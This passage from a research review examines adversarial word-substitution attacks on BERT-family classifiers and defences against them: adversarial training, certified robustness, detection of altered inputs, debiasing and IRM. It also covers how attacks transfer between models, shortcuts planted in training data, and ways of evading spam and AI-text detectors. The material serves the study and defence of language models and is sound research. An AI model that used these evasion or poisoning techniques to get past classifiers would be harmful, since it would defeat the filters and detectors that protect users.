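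FreeLB++ gave the best protection on both datasets and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary texts. Accuracy under attack was highest with 30 steps, while ordinary accuracy was highest with five. TextFooler still succeeded against FreeLB++ on 46% of the AG News stories it attacked. Under BERT-Attack on the same dataset, accuracy was slightly lower with FreeLB++ (41.8%) than with plain FreeLB (43.9%).

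### Training on altered texts

A more direct defence is to attack the training texts and add the altered versions, with their original labels, to the training data. In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) report that this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 16.9% to 34.6% on MR and from 11.3% to 33.4% on MNLI. Accuracy on unaltered MNLI texts fell from 84.0% to 82.3%. They attribute the limited protection to the training examples being fixed, while the attacker searches for new ones against the finished model. A2T partly solves this problem because its gradient-based ranking makes the attack fast enough to repeat during training.

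The protection may also be limited to edits like those in the training data. Training BERT on Charmer's typos, for instance, did nothing to stop TextFooler. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tests whether protection carries over to other edits, using a BERT filter for text messages. The researchers altered 10% of the spam in the training set in two ways, inserting letters and inserting invisible characters. They retrained BERT with these messages added and tested it on spam with seven other kinds of edit. The table shows three of the seven.

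| Edit absent from the limited training | No defence | Trained on two kinds of edit | Trained on all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces inside words | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Hidden codes that reorder text | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The paper concludes that protection transfers almost completely to similar edits, such as added spaces and swapped letters, but much less well to look-alike letters. The evidence for transfer to similar edits is weak, because BERT already caught at least 94% of the spam with those edits without any defence, which left little room for improvement. Accuracy on look-alike letters improved greatly but stayed 20 points below that of full training. This gap may be somewhat overstated, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the altered messages for full training came from the training set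 or the test set.

This defence could even create a shortcut. The researchers altered only spam, so a model could learn to label any message with strange characters as spam. That rule would help against look-alike letters too, but it would also wrongly flag a harmless message copied from a web page with invisible characters in it. After full training, the share of legitimate messages that BERT marked as spam rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. The rise is small and could have other causes. Making the same edits to legitimate messages would test for the shortcut, but the robustness tests used only spam.

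### What a certificate covers

A *certified* defence aims to prove that no permitted edit can change the model's answer. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, define the permitted edits by giving each word $w_i$ a fixed set of synonyms $\mathcal{S}(w_i)$, taken from its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors. The altered versions of a text with $N$ words are then

$$\mathcal{S}_{adv}(x) = \big\{\langle w'_1,\dots,w'_N\rangle \;\big|\; w'_i \in \mathcal{S}(w_i)\cup\{w_i\}\big\}$$

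and a certificate guarantees that the model gives the correct label to all of them. There are usually far too many versions to try each one, so the proof has to work another way.

*Interval propagation* draws a box around the vectors of a word and its synonyms, then calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer could produce from inputs in the box. The invented HotFlip example had the vectors (0.6, 0.2) for "good", (0.9, 0.1) for "great", (0.4, 0.5) for "decent" and (0.1, 0.3) for "fine". The box around them runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in the first number and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" when $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.2$ is above zero. All four words score above zero, with "fine" lowest at 0.1. But the corner (0.1, 0.5) of the box scores −0.1, so the method can't certify the answer, even though none of the words has that vector. The calculated ranges can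 become looser from layer to layer. The calculation also has to follow the model's exact structure, and Bao and colleagues consider the method difficult to adapt to models like BERT.

SAFER uses *random smoothing*, which treats the model as a black box. Like Hauser and colleagues' voting defence, it makes many copies of a text, replaces words in them with randomly chosen synonyms, and combines the model's answers. Suppose the model labels 80% of the possible copies positive and 20% negative, a lead of 60 percentage points. If the synonym lists ensure that a permitted edit can replace at most 25% of these copies, the lead can shrink by at most 50 points, so the combined answer stays positive.

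SAFER's measured robustness depends heavily on how it combines the answers. Li, Xu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 31.8% when SAFER averaged the scores and 78.6% when it counted votes. They warn that this comparison may be unfair, because votes hide the small changes in confidence that guide TextFooler's search. SAFER also did better with the attacker's own synonym list, reaching 46.6% with averaged scores. Differences like these may help explain why Bao and colleagues report 88.1% for SAFER on IMDB under TextFooler, more than twice the figure in the table above.

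S-GBT, the method that gives Bouri and colleagues' paper its name, limits how steeply the model's output can change and how fast that steepness can itself change. If $\delta$ is the change to the input vectors, each output $\mathcal{F}^i$ satisfies

$$\big|\mathcal{F}^i(x+\delta)-\mathcal{F}^i(x)\big| \le \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k}\mathcal{T}_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

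where $\mathcal{M}$ bounds the first derivatives and $\mathcal{T}$ the second. Training keeps both small. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, a convolutional network trained this way scored 90.7% under a particle swarm attack, compared with 67.3% for an earlier method that bounds only the first derivatives.

These figures come from running attacks, so they don't prove that no successful attack exists, although Bouri and colleagues call them certified accuracy. By the paper's definition, they are also percentages of only the texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The S-GBT network's ordinary accuracy was 63.3%, so it would still classify about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. If the same definition applies to the earlier method, its figure is about 49% of all texts, and S-GBT's advantage shrinks from 23 points to eight. S-GBT currently covers convolutional and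 recurrent networks but not BERT.

Even a perfect certificate would cover only replacements with the listed synonyms in the texts it applies to, not typos, added words or sentences with a different structure. A model that predicts entailment from word overlap could be certified on many MNLI pairs where overlap gives the right answer and still fail on HANS.

### Detecting altered texts

A detector leaves the classifier alone and tries to flag altered inputs. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use the network from ELECTRA's pre-training, which learned to spot words that another model had replaced. It picks out the five most suspicious word pieces in a text, and the detector masks them. The classifier then runs on both versions. If $c$ is its original answer and $x^m$ is the masked text, the detection score is

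$$S_x = \big(f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c\big)^2$$

The default threshold is 0.09, so the detector flags a text if masking changes the classifier's confidence by more than 0.3. The idea is that an attack depends on a few carefully chosen replacements, while an ordinary text usually keeps its label when its five oddest pieces are masked.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on a fine-tuned BERT. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary texts, the detector caught 97.5% of the AG News stories altered by TextFooler, 98.1% of those altered by BAE, and 96.3% of the IMDB reviews altered by TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler. The altered texts came from an existing benchmark, so the attackers had not tried to evade the detector. An attacker who could query it might choose replacements that ELECTRA scores as natural.

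RTD-Guard cannot remove a shortcut, because it doesn't retrain the classifier. It is also unlikely to flag the texts that expose one, such as "The doctor paid the actor". No word in that sentence looks like a replacement, and BERT's mistake comes from how it relates the sentence to the premise.

### Methods aimed at shortcuts

Methods for removing shortcuts, often called *debiasing*, concentrate on training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In a *product of experts*, researchers first train a simple model that can use only the suspected cue, such as word overlap. They then train BERT together with it by multiplying their probabilities:

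$$\hat p(y\mid x) = \frac{p_b(y\mid x)\,p_m(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'} p_b(y'\mid x)\,p_m(y'\mid x)}$$

Here $p_b$ comes from the simple model and $p_m$ from BERT. Suppose the simple model gives 90% to entailment and 5% to each of the other labels. If entailment is correct, the combined answer is already good and BERT has little to learn from the pair. If neutral is correct, BERT has to give neutral 18 times the probability of entailment just to make the two equally likely in the combination. Training therefore changes BERT most on the pairs that the simple model gets wrong. After training, the researchers discard the simple model and use BERT alone. The most effective retraining method in *UNMASK* worked in much the same way.

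Another approach gives rare groups of examples more weight. *Group DRO* sorts the training data into groups, such as contradictions with high word overlap, and minimises the error on the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) has the same min-max form as adversarial training, but it minimises the loss on the worst-performing group of real examples instead of the loss under the worst small change to each example. *JTT* ("just train twice") needs no group labels for training. It trains a model once, finds the training examples that the model gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round.

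Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, compared such methods on BERT with their own, InterpoLL. A very small BERT first sorts the training examples into typical ones, which it classifies correctly, and exceptions, which it gets wrong. InterpoLL then mixes the vector of each typical example with that of an exception with the same label. The exception contributes at most half of the mixture, so the mixture gives more weight to the features both examples share and less to the shortcut.

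| Training on MNLI | MNLI | HANS | Stress tests | How easily overlap can be read from BERT's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 62.9% | 2.9 |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 61.9% | 3.9 |
| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 63.1% | 3.1 |
| JTT | 84.1% | 71.8% | 62.8% | 3.9 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.5% | 2.7 |

All four methods improved accuracy on HANS, but only InterpoLL made much difference on a separate collection of stress tests. The last column shows how easily a second network could recover information about word overlap from BERT's vectors, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. The product of experts and JTT made overlap easier to recover, even though they improved BERT's accuracy on HANS. These methods seem to change how BERT uses the cue without removing it from its representation of the text.

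Removing one shortcut can also leave others in place. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained image classifiers on pictures whose backgrounds or watermarks indicated the label. The models relied much more on backgrounds than on watermarks. When both cues were present, accuracy on altered images was usually between the results for each cue alone. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak cue could make a model depend more on a strong one. The same could happen in text, but these experiments do not test it.

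### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) doesn't need a list of suspected cues, but it does need training data from several sources, or *environments*, in which the strength of the cue differs. Grunenwald and colleagues use this form:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

$\Phi$ is the function that produces the scores for each label, $R^e$ is its error in environment $e$, and $w$ is a number that multiplies all the scores. The gradient is zero when scaling the scores up or down would not reduce the error. If a cue is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another, a model that relies on it will be underconfident in the first, overconfident in the second, or both, which increases the penalty. If the cue is equally reliable everywhere, the method cannot identify it as a shortcut.

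Grunenwald and colleagues trained a simple classifier on fixed vectors from DistilBERT. In one experiment, the classifier had to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. They inserted tokens that matched the correct label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test data. Test accuracy was 14.7% with ordinary training and 72.8% with invariant risk minimization (IRM). Across nine such experiments, IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points over ordinary training on test data with the cue reversed, and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data like that used in training. IRM also helped with a natural cue, a person's gender in biographies. When the usual link between gender and profession was reversed, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%.

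These gains may not carry over to a fully fine-tuned BERT, since DistilBERT's own parameters stayed fixed. They also depend on the shortcut being more reliable in some environments than in others. The paper cites earlier work that treated MNLI's genres as environments and found little benefit, perhaps because the cues are about equally reliable across genres.

### Do the gains carry over?

The defence results from Li, Xu and colleagues and Bao and colleagues cover ordinary test sets and attacked versions of them. They show that training can greatly reduce TextFooler's success, but not whether the defended models do any better on HANS or on Kaushik and colleagues' revised reviews. Similarly, the HANS scores in Korakakis and colleagues' comparison don't show how word replacement would affect the debiased models.

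Chen and colleagues' experiment on MNLI comes closer to a cross-test. The defence SAFER made BERT harder to fool with synonyms but more likely to miss an antonym that changed the meaning. If both kinds of error had the same cause, a defence against one should not have made the other worse. The result does not settle whether defences remove shortcuts, because BERT can miss an antonym without relying on a shortcut.

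Conversely, one experiment suggests that removing a shortcut protects a model against edits that use the same cue. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers on IMDB reviews in which Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. They then inserted the misleading name into test reviews, much as an attacker might.

| Training | Unedited reviews | Reviews with the misleading name |
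|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 57.4% |
| IRM, strong penalty | 71.6% | 67.1% |

IRM cut the damage from 18.5 points to 4.5, though opposite effects on positive and negative reviews partly cancel in these averages. It also scored more than four points lower on unedited reviews. The test used only the names that had served as cues in training, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would also resist synonym swaps.

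Defences against synonym attacks probably do little to improve performance on HANS. Imagine a model that predicts entailment whenever every word in the hypothesis has a close match in the premise. Given the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", it correctly accepts "The actor paid the doctor". It still accepts the sentence if an attacker changes "doctor" to "physician", because the two words match closely. But it also wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor". The model is unaffected by such synonym swaps, yet it fails every HANS pair that tests the overlap rule.

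Adversarial training could produce a model that withstands synonym swaps but still relies on word overlap. A model that counts only exact matches might reject a hypothesis that uses "physician" in place of the premise's word, and training would penalise that error. The model could fix it by learning to count near-synonyms as matches, but it would still judge entailment by overlap. To unlearn that rule, it needs pairs where the words match but the answer is not entailment. MNLI has few of these, and small changes to the vectors of existing pairs do not add more.

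Debiasing may remove a shortcut without protecting the model against attacks that use rare words or misspellings. Training with a product of experts can teach BERT that word overlap is not enough for entailment, but it adds no examples of such words, so the model could still misread "odoriferous" or "inspird".

Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI in four ways: normally, with FreeLB, with a product of experts, and with both. They would then evaluate all four models on the non-entailment half of HANS and on synonym swaps that people had judged valid. If attacks succeed mainly because of the overlap shortcut, FreeLB alone should improve the HANS score, and the product of experts alone should make the swaps less effective.

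## Does the weakness lie in the model or in the data?

Researchers can also look for the cause of an attack's success by changing either the model or the training data while keeping the other fixed. An attack *transfers* if an altered text that fools one model also fools another. Suppose two models learned from the same labelled reviews, and "network" occurred only in negative ones. Both could have learned this association, so replacing "web" with "network" in a positive review may fool both. If the attack doesn't transfer, the cause probably lies in the model it fooled, for example in its tokeniser or its random starting weights.

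Both inferences have exceptions. An edit that changes the correct answer also "transfers", because every good model will change its prediction. Transfer may also come from a shared tokeniser or shared pre-training text rather than from the labelled data. A failure to transfer can hide a shared weakness. Attacks stop at the first wrong answer, so an altered text may lie only just across the first model's decision boundary, and a second model with the same weakness may still get it right.

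### How often word replacements transfer

Jin and colleagues tested whether texts that TextFooler altered to fool one model also fooled another, and Li and colleagues did the same for BERT-Attack. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) ran PWWS and a genetic attack on 63 classifiers. These included BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which they group as the BERT family. The last column gives the share of altered texts that the second model got wrong.

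| Attack and dataset | Model attacked | Second model | Errors by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, IMDB | Convolutional network | BERT | 9.8% |
| TextFooler, IMDB | Recurrent network | BERT | 12.1% |
| BERT-Attack, IMDB | Recurrent network | BERT | 17% |
| BERT-Attack, IMDB | BERT-large | BERT | 29% |
| PWWS, AG News | Recurrent network | BERT family | 19.0% |
| PWWS, AG News | BERT family | BERT family | 39.6% |
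| TextFooler, SNLI | ESIM | BERT | 40.7% |
| BERT-Attack, MNLI | ESIM | BERT | 40% |
| BERT-Attack, MNLI | BERT-large | BERT | 55% |

On IMDB, the texts TextFooler generated to attack older networks hardly transferred to BERT. BERT misclassified 9.8% of them, compared with 9.1% of unaltered reviews. The real effect is probably a little larger than this difference, because the older networks had classified the original reviews correctly, which suggests that these were easier than average.

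Attacks transfer better between BERT-family models than from other models to them, although all the models for a given task were trained on the same labelled texts. The extra transfer must come from something else the family shares, such as pre-training or word pieces. Triggers added to a text can also transfer to BERT from older designs. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), triggers made for a recurrent network cut a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%.

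Transfer is highest on NLI, where the datasets have the best-documented clues. But edits also change the correct answer most often on NLI, so changed or unclear labels could account for a good part of the 55%.

Yuan and colleagues also varied one property of the models at a time. The baseline was transfer between two copies of a model that differed only in their random starting values. With PWWS on AG News, changing how the model splits text lowered transfer by 28.6 points from this baseline. Changing the architecture lowered it by 19.7 points, changing the word vectors by 8.5 and changing the number of layers by 6.6. The order was the same for the genetic attack, but none of these changes lowered transfer by more than 5 points on either dataset. The model's effect on transfer therefore depends heavily on the attack.

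### Attacks built from word counts

Yuan and colleagues then built an attack from the training data alone, without using any model. For a text with correct label $z$, they scored the replacement of a word $w$ with a synonym $\hat w$ by

$$h(z, w \to \hat w) = \big[\mathrm{PMI}(w,z) - \mathrm{PMI}(\hat w,z)\big] + \sum_{z' \neq z}\big[\mathrm{PMI}(\hat w,z') - \mathrm{PMI}(w,z')\big].$$

The first part is how much association with the correct label the text loses, and the second is how much association with wrong labels it gains. The attack never queries the target model, and it applies the highest-scoring replacements until it has changed 30% of the words.

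These replacements fooled the BERT family on 19.7% of AG News stories and 45.1% of MR sentences. A second set of rules, based on the scores of six trained models instead of word counts, raised those rates to 33.0% and 58.3%. PWWS, which searches for replacements by querying the model under attack, reached 33.2% and 78.5%. The replacements based only on word counts caused more than half as many errors as PWWS on both datasets.

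This is some of the most direct evidence that attacks exploit associations in the data, but it has no control. Replacing 30% of the words with random synonyms would also cause some errors, and Yuan and colleagues do not report how many. The rules also vary in how well they support this explanation. In the MR training data, "toilet" occurs only in negative reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones, which has little to do with either word's meaning. Replacing "average" with "mediocre", however, makes a review harsher. The six-model rules also include replacing "glorious" with "splendiferous", which is not in the training data, so no model can have learned from that data to associate it with a label.

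Three altered news stories fooled all 63 models. In one, about a Senate bill to increase NASA's budget, the attack only replaced "cut" with "contract". This story could reasonably count as either science or politics, so it may have been close to every model's decision boundary before the attack.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The smallest change to a model is to retrain it with different random numbers. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the standard BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

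On ordinary MNLI pairs, the copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. They differed far more on HANS. In each example below, the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% |
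| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor | The senators ran | 14% | 70% | 41% |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author | The athletes saw the author | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Every copy failed on the last two kinds of pair, so chance in fine-tuning cannot explain those failures. They must come from MNLI, the pre-trained model or the architecture, which all the copies share. For the first three kinds, MNLI apparently does not determine which rule a copy learns. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many equally good end points, and that the random numbers determine which one it reaches.

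The original HANS study reported that BERT got 0% of the subject-object swaps right. That result was at the bottom of the range across fine-tuned copies, and a study of a different copy might have found that BERT handles swaps better than chance. The same caution applies to attack results, since many studies attack a single fine-tuned copy.

### When the overlap heuristic appears

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, varied the amount of fine-tuning data rather than the model. They fine-tuned the larger BERT on between 25 and 16,000 MNLI pairs, leaving out neutral ones. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from the model's internal vectors. If these vectors reflect the HANS heuristics, the probe should do worse on HANS than on MNLI. The scores come from layer 23 of 24.

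| Fine-tuning data | Probe's accuracy on MNLI | Probe's accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% |
| 25 MNLI pairs | 59% | 67% |
| 100 MNLI pairs | 58% | 68% |
| 1,000 MNLI pairs | 71% | 70% |
| 8,000 MNLI pairs | 73% | 58% |
| 16,000 MNLI pairs | 86% | 72% |
| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS pairs | 83% | 83% |

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the heuristics are absent after pre-training and emerge during fine-tuning, somewhere above 1,000 pairs. A gap would be hard to detect between scores as low as 59% and 61%, so they also probed a pre-trained DeBERTa. It scored 68% on MNLI and 70% on HANS, again with no sign of the heuristics. A model that has never seen an entailment label has no rule for predicting one, but its pre-training may still make some rules easier to learn than others.

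The gap was largest in the last five layers and usually peaked just before the final one. In the first 19 layers, the probe stayed below 60% on both datasets.

After fine-tuning on 16,000 pairs, the model answered HANS at chance level, yet the probe could still extract the right answer 72% of the time, helped by training on HANS labels. A second probe used no labels and only looked for a pattern in which a statement and its negation get opposite values. It stayed close to chance on HANS unless the fine-tuning data included HANS pairs. The information is therefore still present after fine-tuning, but the model does not seem to use it to separate true statements from false ones.

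The results come from one model, and its fall to 58% at 8,000 pairs is unexplained. The trend also may not continue beyond 16,000 pairs, which are only about 4% of MNLI.

### Pre-training and size

Some models partly overcome the heuristics when fine-tuned on all of MNLI. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned models of different sizes on the full training set for four epochs (passes through the data). Chance level on HANS is 50%.

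| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT, standard | 110 million | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.0% | 82.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 84.2% | 69.2% |

RoBERTa-base has the same basic architecture as the standard BERT and is about the same size, but it was pre-trained for longer and on more text. After training on the same labelled pairs, it scored almost nine points higher than BERT on HANS. *UNMASK* likewise confirmed fewer shortcuts for RoBERTa than for BERT. Parameter count alone explains little, since ALBERT matched the standard BERT with a tenth of the parameters.

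Bhargava and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that longer training helps because models take longer to learn from the few MNLI pairs that contradict the heuristics. The benefit also depends on the model. When the researchers trained RoBERTa-large mainly on pairs that were hard for it, about a quarter of MNLI was enough for good results on both test sets, but adding another 13% of the data destroyed its performance on HANS. They found no such subset for standard BERT.

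Even the training program affects the score. Standard BERT scored 69% with one program that Bhargava and colleagues used and 54% with another. This 15-point difference is about twice the gain from a product of experts in the comparison by Korakakis and colleagues, so a debiasing method needs to be compared with a baseline trained in exactly the same way.

Bhargava and colleagues combined misspellings with a test for shortcuts by inserting random characters into 30% of the content words in MNLI pairs that the models found hard. BERT's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailment pairs and fell by 29 on contradictions, although random damage might be expected to push predictions in all directions. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 12 points on entailment pairs and fell by 8 on contradictions. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that typos hide the subtler evidence, so the models fall back on whatever word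 overlap remains between the two sentences. If so, a typo can expose a shortcut even though it contains no misleading cue. But they did not measure overlap in these pairs, and typos lower it, which should have made entailment predictions less likely under a simple overlap rule.

### AdvGLUE and newer encoders

In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues released AdvGLUE, a fixed set of attacked texts for comparing models on five tasks from the GLUE collection. They altered texts to fool a BERT, a RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTas, and kept only those that also fooled the other two. They also discarded texts in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the set only if at least four agreed on the original label.

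These steps removed around 90% of the texts. The automatic filters for transfer and amount of editing removed 60% to 80%. Of the texts that remained, people failed to agree on 30% to 40% and gave another 20% to 30% a new label. Most of the rejected texts were therefore never shown to people, and many failed simply because they did not transfer, although the paper's summary attributes the removals to changed meanings and misled readers.

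AdvGLUE also includes distracting additions and examples written by people, which did not go through these filters. The last two columns cover only the filtered texts from TextFooler and TextBugger, the attack that mainly uses typos.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 32.0 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 57.2 |
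| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 74.9 |

The ranking is unfair to BERT and RoBERTa because every filtered text had already fooled a model of each type. DeBERTa's lead may partly reflect this. ELECTRA's result is more informative, since ELECTRA was not used to select the texts and still scored lower than RoBERTa. The BERT in the table was also not the copy used for selection, but a new one fine-tuned with a different random seed. It classified 42% of the TextFooler examples correctly, even though all of them had fooled the earlier copy. Examples that fool three models are therefore not guaranteed to fool a new copy of one of them.

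In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT and older encoders to detect AI-written news, setting each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts. On unaltered text, ModernBERT caught 94.3% of the AI-written texts, compared with 88.7% for BERT, 87.3% for RoBERTa and 73.9% for DeBERTa. They attacked only ModernBERT, after training it on altered texts. It caught 69.6% of texts with synonym replacements, 51.2% of paraphrased texts and 43.5% of texts with look-alike characters. Because they did not run the same tests on the other encoders, these figures cannot show whether ModernBERT's newer design makes it more robust.

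Teja and colleagues improved the results by cleaning up each text and giving the classifier a measure of how much the cleaning had changed it. The detector then caught 85.4% of the paraphrased texts. However, they describe editing only the AI-written texts for adversarial training. If the improved detector was trained on the same data, it could have learned the same kind of shortcut as a filter trained only on altered spam, and the added measurements would have made that shortcut easier to learn.

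### Planting a shortcut in the data

The cleanest way to separate the effect of the model from that of the data is to put a known cue into the training set. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, did this for BERT and three much larger Llama models. In one experiment, they added the word "honestly" to all five-star Yelp reviews, to none of the one-star reviews and to a rising share of those in between. After fine-tuning, they tested each model on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed. The table gives the drop in points of macro F1, which weights all labels equally.

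| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly", in Yelp reviews | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| A country or a city, in texts labelled by emotion | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style, in texts labelled by emotion | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Opinion of the aroma, in reviews of how a beer feels in the mouth | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

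Within a row, the planted pattern is the same for every model, so the differences come from the models and how they were fine-tuned. The data also matters, since the drops usually shrank when Zhou and colleagues weakened the link between cue and label.

The country and city cue shows that a shortcut does not have to depend on surface form. The test reviews named places that had not appeared as cues in training, but BERT's score still fell by 42.7 points. It had apparently learned to tell countries from cities and used that distinction as a shortcut.

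Larger models were not reliably safer. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had by far the largest drop with "honestly", but Zhou and colleagues do not mark it as statistically significant, which suggests that the model's results varied widely. The results of the style experiments are somewhat more uncertain because a language model rewrote the texts and may have changed the correct label of some.

The Llama models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these scores are not a guide to current systems. The 2026 *perturber* tests cover newer models, but they did not involve planting a cue in the training data, so they cannot show whether a shortcut caused the changed answers.
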